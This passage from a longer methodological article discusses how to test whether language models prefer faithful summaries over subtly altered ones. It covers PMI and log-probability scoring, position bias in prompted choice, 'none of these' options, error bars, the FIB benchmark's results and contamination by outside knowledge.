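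The copied passage ranks first on all four scores. A model can easily predict a passage it has just processed, so the copied passage is probable given the source. It is also long and specific, which makes it very improbable without the source, so PMI increases its lead. All four scores are sensitive to whether the source contains a summary's words, which differs from whether the source supports the summary's claim.

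### Where PMI goes wrong

In the library story, options A and B differ in one word, so dividing by length makes little difference, but PMI can still reverse the result. In the earlier example, the model gave "March" a probability of 0.6 and "2029" a probability of 0.02 with the news item in the prompt. Suppose that without the news item it gives them 0.05 and 0.0005. Adding the news item then makes "March" 12 times as likely and "2029" 40 times as likely, so PMI selects option B, which is wrong, even though "March" is 30 times as likely as "2029" with the news item in the prompt.

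This can happen because an unusual word such as 2029 becomes much more probable when it appears anywhere in the source. Splices from within the source are therefore a difficult case for PMI, so it makes sense to report plain log-probability as well.

The probability without the source is also hard to measure. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, found that estimates of it varied widely because language models do not learn to score isolated fragments of text. They therefore kept a short piece of the prompt to indicate what kind of text should follow, such as the word "because" for a question about causes. For a summary, the experimenter could delete the article but keep the instruction to summarise it and the heading "Summary:".

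### Different wordings of the same claim

Holtzman and colleagues wanted to correct for what they call surface-form competition. A language model spreads its probability over every possible string of words, including many that are not among the options. In one of their examples, the question is what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". A model may give the highest probability to "bathtub", which isn't an option. That leaves less probability for "whirlpool bath", so a worse option made of more common words can score higher.

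Holtzman and colleagues compared scoring methods on 16 sets of multiple-choice questions, using GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of eight sizes. PMI gave the best or joint best result on 62.5% to 86.7% of the sets, depending on the model. On HellaSwag, however, the largest model scored 77.2% by log-probability per token and 53.5% by PMI. They suggest that the wrong answers in HellaSwag are odd in themselves, so a model can assign them low probability regardless of how well they fit the question. Spliced summaries have the same weakness when the splice leaves clumsy wording. Log-probability rewards a model for assigning that wording low probability, whereas PMI subtracts most of this effect because the wording is just as clumsy without the source.

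Their evidence that competition explains PMI's advantage is less convincing. They rearranged a set of questions about cause and effect so that the model scored the same sentence after different contexts. With only one wording to score, there is no competition, so plain log-probability should be more accurate than before. Its accuracy rose for four of the eight models, stayed the same for one and fell for three.

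Competition matters for summaries when the options use different words. "The council will shut the Mill Road library in March" is as faithful as option A, but the news item uses "close", so the version with "shut" will probably score lower. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competition cannot change the choice if the total probability of all the strings that are not options is smaller than the gap between the two best options. Whole summaries never come close to meeting this condition, because nearly all the probability belongs to other strings. A log-probability of −18, for example, is about 15 in a billion. But if two summaries are identical up to a single word, the experimenter can apply the condition to that word. "March" leads "2029" by 0.58, and all other continuations share 0.38, so competition cannot reverse the result.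 This is another reason to change as little as possible when making a splice.

### Asking the model to choose

In prompted choice, the experimenter gives the model the source, lists the summaries under letters and asks which one the source fully supports. This is often the only option, because likelihood scoring needs the probability of every token in a supplied text, and many commercial models do not provide it. Some give probabilities only for the tokens they generate, which would not be enough to score a supplied summary. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, used such probabilities to measure how confident OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini was in its answer letter.

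Several companies now sell decision models, which return a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text. These probabilities are not likelihood scores either, and they depend on the order of the list. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, gave three such models lists of five identical copies of a correct answer. Each copy should have received 20%, but the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities averaged between 17 and 79 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions chose the first copy in 76% to 98% of its answers, depending on the dataset.

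Ordinary language models can also favour a position on the list or a particular label. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, moved all the correct answers in a large exam benchmark to the same letter. A 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama scored 53.1% with the original order, 68.2% when every correct answer was A, and 41.2% when every correct answer was D.

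To find out whether the letters or the positions caused the bias, they first shuffled the letters, so that the list might run B, D, A, C. This hardly changed the bias in gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model. When they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen answer, most of the bias disappeared, so in that model it came mainly from the letters. Other models still markedly preferred certain positions. Telling gpt-3.5-turbo that the options were in random order did not help, and asking it to reason step by step made little difference.

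Those models are old, and newer ones are much less affected by the order of the options. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the options of a law school admission test changed between 0.5% and 6.2% of leading models' answers. Small models changed 25% to 30% of theirs, but about as often from wrong to right as from right to wrong, which suggests they were guessing rather than favouring a position.

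A model's total score can barely move even when many of its answers change. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, gave several models 1,700 difficult questions with the options in eight different orders. When they reversed the options, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol lost 56 correct answers and gained 62, so its score rose by six questions. They also asked every question eight times in the original order, and many answers still changed. For the six general-purpose language models, reordering increased the share of questions with a changed answer by 2 to 7 percentage points over repetition. For Jev, a decision model, the increase was about 26 points. Without the repeated runs, an experimenter might blame the order for changes that are mostly random.

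These studies used exam questions, and position may matter more with summaries. In *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), models chose between summaries written by people and by machines, and position bias was stronger when the two were more alike. Larger models tended to choose the summary presented last, and smaller models the one presented first. A correct summary and a good splice are almost identical, so position could easily decide the choice when the model has missed the altered word.

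### Answering in every order

To cancel out position bias, an experimenter can repeat each item with the options in different orders, as Ovcharov did. Four options have 24 possible orders. Zheng and colleagues used fewer orders through cyclic permutation, which moves each option along one place at a time, with the last option going to the front. Four questions then put every summary under every letter once, and the experimenter averages the results.

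Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) show in *BayesJudge* why a model should be tested with the two summaries in both orders. They treat its preference as the sum of an effect of content and an effect of position, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by that of the other). Swapping the summaries reverses the effect of position but not the effect of content. Suppose a model chooses summary A with log-odds of 3 when A comes first and −1 when it comes second, which correspond to probabilities of 95% and 27%. The effect of content is the average, 1, and the effect of position is the remaining 2. Without position bias, the model would choose A 73% of the time, but an experimenter who tested only the first order would estimate 95%. The calculation assumes that the bias is the same size in both orders.

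For models that return only an answer, the experimenter can either average accuracy over the two orders or count an item as correct only if the model is right in both. A model that always chooses the first summary scores 50% by averaging and 0% by the stricter rule, which therefore exposes position bias. A model that guesses at random scores 50% by averaging and 25% by the stricter rule, so the two kinds of score are not directly comparable.

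In *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (2025), GPT-4o often strongly favoured whichever summary came first, but the main conclusions stayed the same when the researchers averaged over both orders. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites work by Hanna and Feng in which cyclic permutation often improved accuracy. It also cites Tamba's study of four commercial models, in which position bias was detectable only where accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. Above that range, a model makes so few mistakes that a bias is hard to detect. A test with obvious splices could therefore miss a position bias that the model would show on harder items.

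As Ovcharov points out, reordering does not help when a model can recognise an option by its content, such as a splice with a visible seam. It also takes a lot of computation for very long lists, where it matters most. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models increasingly favoured early positions as lists grew. This tendency remained when the researchers reversed the numbering, so it was mainly due to position rather than the labels.

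### Adding "none of these"

A forced choice does not let the model reject every option. If the experimenter offers only options B, C and D of the library story, a model that applies the strict definition of faithfulness has no correct answer. Adding the option "none of these summaries is fully supported" gives it one.

Models have found this kind of option difficult. Tam, Wu and colleagues tested 28 models on exam questions after replacing the correct answer with "None of the above", and scores fell by 30% to 50%. DeepSeek-V3 dropped from 90.8% to 65.7%. Scores hardly changed when the phrase replaced a wrong answer instead, so its presence alone did not cause the drop. The models tended to choose the most plausible of the remaining answers. Scores fell least on mathematics questions, probably because a model can calculate the answer first and then see that it isn't listed. A model can similarly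 check each claim in a summary against the source, but the study did not include summaries.

The wording of the "none" option also affected the results. gpt-4o-mini correctly chose it 49% of the time when it stated that none of the options was correct, but 38% of the time when it read "Answer not found". Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on such questions raised its score from 28.5% to 57.7% when "none" was right, but lowered it from 64.1% to 54.7% when "none" was wrong, so part of the gain came from choosing "none" more often. A choice test therefore needs both items where "none" is right and items where it is wrong, in proportions that the model can't guess. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, though Munot found in October 2026 that two decision models still chose an answer every time from lists that contained no correct one.

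### Whether likelihood and prompting agree

*Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, September 2026) is the largest comparison of the two methods so far. It compares them on 95 open models, with 0.1 billion to 104 billion parameters, using 88,910 multiple-choice questions from 10 datasets. The questions cover subjects such as science, health and common sense, and have about five options on average.

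For the likelihood method, another language model turned every option into a full statement. A question about what type of water formation clouds produce would yield one statement for each possible answer, all with the same structure. The models processed each statement separately, without the question or the other options. Bondielli and colleagues took the statement with the lowest perplexity as the model's choice. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative log-probability per token, so that statement also has the highest log-probability per token. For the prompted method, the models received the question and all its options and had to reply with a letter.

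Accuracy on the statements rose only slightly with model size, while prompted accuracy rose steeply. Small models often did worse when prompted than when scored by likelihood, while large ones did far better. Instruction tuning (further training on following requests) made little difference to the likelihood results, but it let prompting overtake likelihood at a smaller model size. In most models, the difference in perplexity between the first and second choice was close to zero, so small differences in wording could have decided many of the choices.

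Bondielli and colleagues interpret this as a difference between holding a preference and being able to act on it. They think training on instructions mostly improves a model's ability to turn weak preferences into a definite answer. Another possibility is that the statement method misses knowledge that large models have. Unlike PMI, it does not correct for how likely a statement is in itself, and they acknowledge that the wording of the options may have affected the scores.

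In a control experiment, the experimenters gave 51 of the models the question and the full list of options before scoring each option by likelihood. Accuracy then rose with model size about as steeply as it did with prompting. The use of probabilities therefore did not cause the flat statement scores. Whether the model could see the question and the competing answers mattered more.

The study tested question answering, not summaries. It also presented statements without a document, so the models had to rely on what they had learned in training. Likelihood scoring of summaries normally falls between the two set-ups, because the model has the source but not the other options. The results give good reason to expect that a large model could score much lower by likelihood than by prompting on the same splices, but they don't show how big the gap would be. An experimenter with access to the probabilities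 should report both scores.

### Pairs, longer lists and rankings

Scores from tests with different numbers of options are not directly comparable. With k options, a model that guesses at random is right 1/k of the time, which is 50% with two options and 25% with four. In FIB, which uses pairs, BLOOM (an open model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters) gave the correct summary the higher score 72.4% of the time. With three incorrect summaries instead of one, the correct summary would have to score higher than all three. If the three comparisons were independent, this would happen about 38% of the time (0.724³).

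The three comparisons all use the same correct summary, so they are not independent. That summary may score below all three incorrect ones if it contains a rare name, or above all three if it is very easy to predict. The true figure would probably be above 38%, though it could not exceed 72.4% if each incorrect summary were as hard to beat as those in FIB. This estimate doesn't hold for prompted choice, because adding a summary to the list can change how the model judges the others.

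Pairs show most clearly which errors a model overlooks. Longer lists make lucky guesses rarer, but they add position bias and clues from shared wording. A ranking gives the most information per question, since ranking six summaries compares 15 pairs in a single answer. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), five models each ranked six summaries of a document, shown in random order, and the researchers used the ranks to calculate how often one summariser beat another. To test faithfulness, though, the experimenter has to know the right order. Option A should come first, but the definitions don't settle whether B is worse than C. A ranking works better with a graded series, such as a correct summary and versions of it with one, two and three splices.

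Studies of human judges support comparison over rating when summaries are close in quality. Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, had online workers judge the output of four summarisers on 100 articles from CNN/DailyMail and 100 from XSum. Some workers rated each summary from 1 to 5, while others picked the most and the least consistent of the four. The researchers then split the judgments into two halves and measured how well the halves agreed on the summarisers, with 100 as perfect agreement:

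| Method | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 45.6 | 92.8 |
| Picking the best and worst | 87.7 | 90.3 |

The CNN/DailyMail summaries contained few errors, and workers rated many of them 4 or 5, so the ratings barely distinguished the summarisers. Picking the best and worst made the workers look for differences. The XSum summaries varied more in quality, and rating was slightly more reliable for them. A correct summary and its splice resemble the CNN/DailyMail case, so comparison seems better for human checks of a test's options. The study did not use language models as judges, so it does not show whether they would benefit in the same way. Agreement on individual summaries was low with both methods, so a test that depends on single items needs several judges for each.

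### How precise a score is

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to calculate the uncertainty of a benchmark score. If a model answers a proportion p of n independent items correctly, the standard error is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. (The formula gives zero for a model that makes no mistakes, so a perfect score needs a different method.)

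BLOOM scored 72.4% on 3,124 pairs. If the pairs were independent, the standard error would be 0.8 percentage points and the interval about 71% to 74%. But they come from only 500 articles, with an average of six incorrect summaries each, and all the pairs from one article share the same correct summary. If that summary has an unusually low score, the model may fail on every pair from the article. In the extreme case, a model gets either all of an article's pairs right or all of them wrong. The test then has only 500 independent results, which gives a standard error of about 2.0 points and an interval of roughly 68% to 76%. The true standard error lies between these two values, so another model that scored 75% might or might not be better.

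According to r-three's *FIB*, the code released with the benchmark, the researchers calculated the published scores in two steps. They took the median accuracy over three prompts for each summariser that had supplied incorrect summaries, then took a weighted average of those medians. The standard errors above are approximate because they treat each score as a simple proportion.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which take into account how closely the results within a group agree, as measured from the data. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error for a real model was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the simple formula. Choice tests also need clustered errors when several items share an article. An item presented in several orders is still one item, so the experimenter should average its results into one score before calculating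 the error.

When two models take the same test, Miller advises calculating the difference between their scores item by item. Models tend to find the same items hard, and subtracting cancels out this shared difficulty. If each score has a standard error of 2.0 points, the difference between two uncorrelated scores has a standard error of 2.8. A correlation of 0.5 between the models' results reduces this standard error to 2.0 without adding any splices.

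## What the choice experiments found

Researchers have used pairs of summaries to test whether a checker (any program that judges other systems' summaries) can tell a correct summary from an incorrect one. They have also used them to test whether a summarising model itself gives the correct summary a higher score. Guessing scores 50% in both kinds of test, so results about checkers are easily mistaken for results about summarisers. However, a model may identify a mistake when asked about it and still assign the mistaken sentence a higher probability than the correct one.

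### Checkers on 373 pairs of sentences

In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) gave five checkers 373 items. Each item had a sentence from a CNN/DailyMail article and two summary sentences covering the same content, one correct and one incorrect. The same summariser produced both, and online workers had judged which of its sentences were correct. One article reported that a house built for Malcolm Fraser, a former Australian prime minister, had opened for inspection the day after his death. In the incorrect sentence, the home "was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing".

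The checkers were entailment models, which estimate the probability that one sentence follows from another. A checker failed an item if it gave the incorrect sentence a probability at least as high as the correct one.

| Checker | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0% |
| Decomposable attention | 42.6% |
| InferSent | 41.3% |
| SSE | 37.3% |
| BERT | 35.9% |
| ESIM | 32.4% |
| Online workers | 16.1% |

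All five models gave the sentence about the house a probability of at least 96%, and only BERT gave the correct sentence a slightly higher one. Falke and colleagues suggest that the models relied partly on shared words, and that their training data was too different from news. Good results on standard entailment tests did not carry over to this task. Decomposable attention, for example, had scored 86.4% on the test that came with its training data.

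The workers' error rate suggests that some labels are wrong, since similar workers provided them. In a trial on 50 summaries, the merged labels of nine workers agreed with those of two laboratory members with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, which is good but far from perfect. Even a flawless checker would therefore probably score below 100% on these pairs.

The research aimed to find a checker that could pick the draft most likely to be correct when a summariser produces several. For 107 articles, the five sampled drafts included both correct and incorrect ones. BERT ranked an incorrect draft first for 28.0% of these articles, compared with 50.7% for random choice. The summariser's own ranking put an incorrect draft first for 42.1%. This is weak evidence that the ranking favours correct drafts, because the difference from chance is about nine articles. ESIM did slightly better than the summariser's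 own ranking on this sample, but when the researchers used it to choose drafts for 100 new articles, the share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%.

### ChatGPT on the same pairs

Four years later, Luo, Xie and Ananiadou (2023), in *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization*, gave the 373 pairs to an early ChatGPT model, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301. They showed it each article sentence with its two summary sentences and asked which of the two was more consistent with the article. It chose correctly 85.2% of the time. The online workers had scored 83.9% and FactCC 70.0%. The best earlier checker, DAE, which tests the grammatical links between words one at a time, had scored 83.6%.

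The top three results are practically equal. ChatGPT got about five more of the 373 pairs right than the workers did, which is less than the standard error of its score (1.8 percentage points).

Position bias may also have affected the score, since Zheng and colleagues found a strong bias towards certain answer letters in gpt-3.5-turbo. The printed prompt lists the correct summary as A and the incorrect one as B. In a published example the correct sentence comes second, so the order may have varied, but Luo and colleagues do not report testing each pair in both orders.

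The same study shows that an error can be easier to detect in a pair of summaries than in a single one. An article reported that half of a rental company's income came from people on welfare payments, and a summary left out "half of". When asked whether this summary was consistent with the article, ChatGPT accepted it. When given the same summary beside one that kept "half of", ChatGPT chose the correct one and pointed out the missing words.

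The difference also appears in the scores, although the two kinds of test used different items. On a yes-or-no test made from Falke's annotations of whole summaries, ChatGPT's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent summaries) was 63.3%, or 74.3% when it had to explain its reasoning. On most of the six collections that Luo and colleagues used, it recognised over 95% of the consistent summaries but missed many of the inconsistent ones. A model that accepts nearly every summary does badly on a yes-or-no test but can do well on pairs, where it must reject one summary and needs only a slight preference for the correct one. A good score on pairs therefore does not mean that a model would flag a bad summary shown alone, which is how people usually see summaries.

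### Checkers from 2025 and 2026

No 2025 or 2026 model appears to have a published score on the 373 pairs. Researchers still use Falke's annotations, but to test judgments of single summaries. *Rating Roulette* (2025), a study of how inconsistent language models are as judges, includes them in a larger collection that labels each summary consistent or inconsistent. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on a model developed by Thomson Reuters, also uses them for yes-or-no questions.

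Rerunning the test on the old pairs would probably reveal little. ChatGPT had already matched the human score in 2023, and the labels are so noisy that it would be hard to tell whether a model that scored 90% was missing errors or disagreeing with bad labels. A proper test of current checkers needs harder pairs with more reliable labels.

In *Does Context Matter?*, Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 2,000 harder pairs, each containing two responses to a task that comes with a text. They tested 11 models built to act as judges and seven general-purpose ones. The best, OpenAI's o1, barely reached 55%, but a model had to choose correctly with the responses shown in both orders, so guessing would score only 25%. Several criteria besides faithfulness decide which response is better, so the result doesn't show how often o1 would miss a splice, and o1 is also an old model by now.

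*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) pairs the same question with two versions of a text, only one of which contains enough information to answer it. This resembles the design with two versions of the library story, but the model answers questions instead of choosing summaries.

Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, train summarisers on generated pairs of similarly worded summaries of the same document. They use several automatic checkers to identify the more faithful summary in each pair, and discard pairs on which the checkers' results conflict strongly. The similar wording serves the same purpose as a small splice in a test. By the researchers' measurements, training on these pairs made summaries more faithful in both older and newer models.

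### How FIB tests a summariser's own preference

Most of the evidence on which summaries summarising models prefer comes from FIB, the benchmark that Tam and colleagues released in 2022. It compares the likelihoods a model assigns to paired news summaries, rather than asking the model to judge them.

To make the correct summaries, the researchers took the reference summaries of 500 XSum and 100 CNN/DailyMail articles and removed anything the articles did not support. About 90% of the XSum summaries and about 30% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries needed editing. One reference described a man who went missing in Vietnam while climbing "the country's highest mountain". The article gave the mountain's name and height but not its rank, so the researchers changed the phrase to "a mountain". They also cut a long sentence about a girl, her dead father and a car in a ditch to "A girl has been found in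 a crashed car."

The incorrect XSum summaries came from seven summarisers trained on that dataset. For CNN/DailyMail, the researchers used 15 systems that copy sentences or parts of sentences from the article, and took the labels from Zhang, Wan and Bansal's study of misleading copied summaries. They paired every incorrect summary with the correct one for its article, which gave 3,124 pairs from 500 XSum articles and 457 pairs from 96 CNN/DailyMail articles. Another four CNN/DailyMail articles had no incorrect summaries to pair.

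Four of the researchers annotated the summaries, two to each summary. They agreed 91.3% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. They allowed common sense but counted facts such as the capital of a country or the rules of a sport as outside knowledge. Option D in the library story would therefore have been an incorrect summary, because its remark about Belfast, though true, relied on outside knowledge.

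The experiments covered 23 models from six families, all dating from 2022 or earlier, with 1 billion to 176 billion parameters. Each model received the article in three prompts, one of which was just the article.

### Results on XSum

When summaries were scored by PMI per token, every model except one gave the correct summary the higher score in more than half of the pairs. BLOOM did so in 72.4% of them. GPT-J, which has only 6 billion parameters, had the highest rate, at 75.4%.

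One of BLOOM's mistakes concerned a prize for African leaders who governed well and then left office. The article reported that there was no winner, for the fourth time in five years. BLOOM gave a higher score to a summary in which the African Union had announced the winner than to the correct summary. It also gave a higher score to a summary that moved the unveiling of a statue from the village of Timperley to a museum in Manchester. Tam and colleagues note that both summaries added false information instead of rearranging what was in the articles.

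Larger models did slightly better. The OPT models improved from 69.7% with 1.3 billion parameters to 75.1% with 175 billion. The BLOOM models improved from 68.8% with 1.1 billion parameters to 72.6% with 3 billion, but the 176-billion version did no better than the 3-billion one.

Training made a bigger difference. T0 and FLAN-T5 were trained on many tasks, including summarising XSum articles. The largest FLAN-T5 scored 63.7%, and the larger of the two T0 models scored 46.6%, the only result below chance. T5-LM-Adapt, a related model of the same size without that training, scored 69.8%. Tam and colleagues suggest that training on XSum's reference summaries made T0 and FLAN-T5 more likely to favour unsupported details.

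Another test in the paper supports this explanation. The models chose between the edited reference and the original, unsupported one. T5-LM-Adapt preferred the edited version 81.7% of the time, FLAN-T5 59.0% and T0 only 29.6%. The paper summarises accuracy on this test as around 80%, which is wrong for FLAN-T5 and T0, the models trained on XSum. Those models were also trained on many other tasks, so the comparison can't prove that XSum was responsible, but training on XSum would be expected to produce a preference for the uncorrected references.

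### How the score and the options change the result

The researchers repeated the XSum test with other kinds of contrast option and with all four likelihood scores. The table shows how often BLOOM preferred the correct reference, as a percentage:

| Alternative to the correct reference | PMI per token | PMI | Log-probability | Log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect summary from a summariser | 72.4 | 59.3 | 48.6 | 32.1 |
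| Faithful summary from a summariser | 46.2 | 48.9 | 24.5 | 24.3 |
| Original reference with unsupported details | 84.9 | 53.0 | 70.6 | 26.5 |
| FactCC swap or negation | 75.1 | 72.9 | 98.5 | 97.8 |
| MFMA summary | 88.1 | 84.7 | 78.8 | 73.1 |

The main result depends on the score. None of the 23 models gave the correct summary a higher plain log-probability than a summariser's incorrect one in more than half the pairs. All of them gave the incorrect one a higher log-probability per token in at least about two thirds of the pairs. Tam and colleagues favour PMI per token because it "enables models to best distinguish" the two kinds of summary. That argument is somewhat circular, because it assumes that the models can distinguish them and that a score showing otherwise must be at fault.

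The summaries in the "faithful" row are machine-written but as correct as the reference, and they had a higher log-probability than the reference about three times out of four. Much of the apparent preference for errors is therefore a preference for machine-written text, which tends to use more predictable wording than a journalist does.

To separate the two effects, one can look at the faithful and incorrect summaries that each summariser produced. The next table shows how often BLOOM preferred the reference to each kind, using PMI per token:

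| Summariser | Against its faithful summaries | Against its incorrect summaries |
|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 56.8% | 72.1% |
| BART-large | 41.9% | 65.0% |
| BLOOM-560m | 71.4% | 92.7% |
| distil-BART | 51.1% | 65.1% |
| distil-PEGASUS | 27.0% | 62.9% |
| PEGASUS | 25.8% | 59.6% |
| T5-large | 70.6% | 85.1% |

For all seven summarisers, BLOOM chose the reference more often when the alternative was incorrect than when it was faithful, by 14 to 36 points. This is better evidence that the score responds to errors than the 72.4% figure, because each summariser's style is roughly the same in both columns. With plain log-probability, the gaps are in the same direction but only 3 to 16 points, which supports the researchers' choice of score without relying on the circular argument. The comparison is still rough, because the two columns involve different articles and some summarisers wrote very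 few faithful summaries.

The second table also shows how much the overall score depends on which models supplied the errors. BLOOM easily rejected errors from BLOOM-560m and T5-large, but scored only 60% to 72% on those from the other five models. Without those two models in the benchmark, BLOOM's overall score would have been clearly lower.

The results differed again for artificial errors. All 23 models easily rejected MFMA's summaries, scoring 83% to 89% on XSum and 92% to 100% on CNN/DailyMail. The researchers had removed any summaries that turned out to be correct. Scores also depended on which model had filled in the blanks. BLOOM scored 95.0% when it was BART-base and 79.6% when it was T5-base.

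FactCC's swaps of names and dates were about as hard for BLOOM as real errors. T0, however, had the highest score of the 23 models against these swaps (89.8%) and the lowest against real errors.

The choice of score matters most for small swaps. When FactCC had changed a date, BLOOM chose the correct summary every time by log-probability but 60.0% of the time by PMI per token. Tam and colleagues think log-probability does well because the altered sentences are often clumsy. Another plausible explanation is that PMI handles splices poorly when the inserted words come from the source itself, as with "March" and "2029" in the library story. The published percentages are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

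### The preference for copied text

On CNN/DailyMail the results were reversed. Using PMI per token, the models scored the correct summary higher in only 8% to 18% of pairs. BLOOM's figure is 9.6% in the paper's text and 9.2% in its table. Taken alone, these results make it look as if language models usually favour false summaries.

But a system had copied the text of the incorrect summary from the article, while a journalist had written the correct one in partly new words. A model that favours copied text would therefore choose the incorrect summary in almost every pair, whether or not it was sensitive to the error.

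The researchers did include a control for this, in which the copied summary was faithful. BLOOM's preference for the journalist's summary hardly depended on whether the copied one was correct:

| Score | Against faithful copied summaries | Against incorrect copied summaries |
|---|---|---|
| PMI per token | 10.8% | 9.2% |
| PMI | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| Log-probability | 16.7% | 16.6% |
| Log-probability per token | 0.3% | 1.8% |

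Copying therefore explains nearly all of the result. Tam and colleagues conclude that models prefer text copied from the article whether or not it is accurate. The preference for copied text is well supported. It is less certain that accuracy makes no difference, because a very strong preference for copying can hide a weak preference for accuracy. The six models based on T5 chose the journalist's summary at least twice as often when the copied one was incorrect (T0-3B went from 7.0% to 17.7%, for example). Some of that increase may come from differences in the mix of copying systems that produced the correct and incorrect summaries.

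The labels are also a problem. At most 80 of the copied summaries that Zhang, Wan and Bansal studied were unfaithful in the strict sense. FIB labels 457 copied summaries from the same source as incorrect, so most of them must have milder faults, such as a pronoun that refers to nothing. A model that scores such a summary highly has not necessarily favoured a false claim. Some of the errors are real, though. In the copied summary of an article about Oliver Minatel, an airline passenger whom a stranger tried to choke, a sentence about Minatel comes directly before one in which "the man" keeps trying to leave his seat, so the victim appears to be the attacker.

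A fairer test would use two copied summaries, one faithful and one unfaithful. In the version of the library story that ends with "It will have a children's room", the faithful option would put that sentence after the one about the new Dunmore library, and the unfaithful option would put it after the one about closing Mill Road. Both options would consist entirely of source sentences, so a preference for copying could not determine the result. The paper reports no such comparison, although FIB contains labelled copied summaries of both kinds. Anyone running the test would first have to pick out the strictly unfaithful ones.

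### Models and their own mistakes

Tam and colleagues also had the seven XSum summarisers score one another's incorrect summaries. With PMI per token, six of the seven scored the correct reference above their own errors less than a third of the time, while BLOOM-560m did so 52.8% of the time. PEGASUS scored the reference higher in 22.8% of cases when the errors were its own and in 96.9% when they came from T5-large.

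This result is partly due to the method. The summarisers used greedy decoding, taking the most probable token at every step, so their summaries will almost always have a higher log-probability per token than one a person wrote. The models scored the correct reference above their own incorrect summaries between 0% and 0.4% of the time on that measure. PMI per token removes only part of this advantage.

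Related models also shared weaknesses. Distil-PEGASUS, a smaller model made from PEGASUS, did about as badly against PEGASUS's errors (18.9%) as against its own (19.7%). Testing several models on errors collected from just one therefore puts that model's close relatives at a disadvantage. It is safest to take errors from several unrelated summarisers and to report each model's results on its own errors separately.

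FIB did not run this experiment on the large models, such as BLOOM and OPT-175B, so it is only a reasonable guess that they would also have favoured their own mistakes.

### What remains untested on current models

No one seems to have replicated FIB on models from 2025 or 2026, or run a similar likelihood test with correct and incorrect summaries of a document. One reason may be that many commercial models do not allow likelihood scoring, though the experiment is possible with open models. The recent study with the most similar method, by Bondielli and colleagues, compared likelihood with prompting but did not include summaries. Likelihood accuracy rose only slightly with model size there too, so the small effect of model size in FIB may well hold for newer models.

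The preference for copied text will probably persist under likelihood scoring, because copied text is also easy for newer models to predict. It may matter much less in prompted choice, where the model can compare the summaries' claims. Nobody appears to have tested either prediction with current models.

The harm from training on unsupported references is harder to predict. XSum was a substantial part of a 2020 summariser's training data, but it is probably a very small part of a current general-purpose model's. A test on edited and original references, like the one that T0 failed, would show whether current models still favour unsupported summaries. The results for models' own errors most need repeating, because they come from seven small summarisers and the method exaggerated the effect.

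A replication should use new articles rather than simply reuse FIB's pairs. XSum and CNN/DailyMail have been public for years, so current models may have learned the articles and their original references. The benchmark also covers only news, and its XSum articles had to fit within 512 tokens, about a page of text, so some of the new articles should be much longer.

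## When outside knowledge or retrieval can solve the test

A choice test puts the source in the prompt, but a model can sometimes pick the correct summary without using it. Suppose the library story were a real news report from 2019. A model might prefer "March" to "2029" because the source gives March, the report was in its training data, a search tool found the report online, or councils rarely announce a closure ten years ahead. The test counts the answer as correct in every case.

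### The argument and its premises

The objection to such a test has two premises and a conclusion:

- A model should be able to pass a test of invention only by using the source.
- If memory or a search tool can identify the correct summary, a high score does not show that the model relied on the source.
- A high score therefore does not show that the model rarely invents content.

Requiring every item to be solvable only from the source is too strict. Nearly any test about real events contains some items that a well-informed model could guess, and a few of them do little harm. The share of the score that outside knowledge could explain matters more, and an experimenter can measure it. Outside knowledge also casts doubt only on high scores. A model that chooses "2029" with the news item in its prompt has failed to follow the source, whatever it knew beforehand.

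A model may be able to recall the closing date or find it by searching, and still take it from the source. When outside knowledge and the source give the same answer, the experimenter can't tell which one the model used, and so needs items on which the two differ.

If the test is meant to predict performance on other documents, scores from well-known news stories are likely to be too optimistic. A model that relies on memory will do well on famous events but badly on the minutes of yesterday's meeting. People mostly want summaries of documents they don't already know, and many of those are new or private.

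Background knowledge is a legitimate help when a model uses it to understand the source, but not when the model uses it in place of the source. An editor who knows Northern Irish politics will misread fewer articles about Belfast, and a model likewise needs background knowledge to work out whom "the First Minister" refers to. Changing a fact in the source can show which way a model is using its knowledge. If the news item were changed to give June as the closing date, a model that used its knowledge to interpret the item would choose June, while a model that recalled the original report would still choose March.

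A test that rewards true answers from any source measures factuality and doesn't show how well a model keeps to a document. Factuality is often the right thing to measure in a system that answers questions, because its users want the truth wherever it comes from.

### Question benchmarks that measure knowledge

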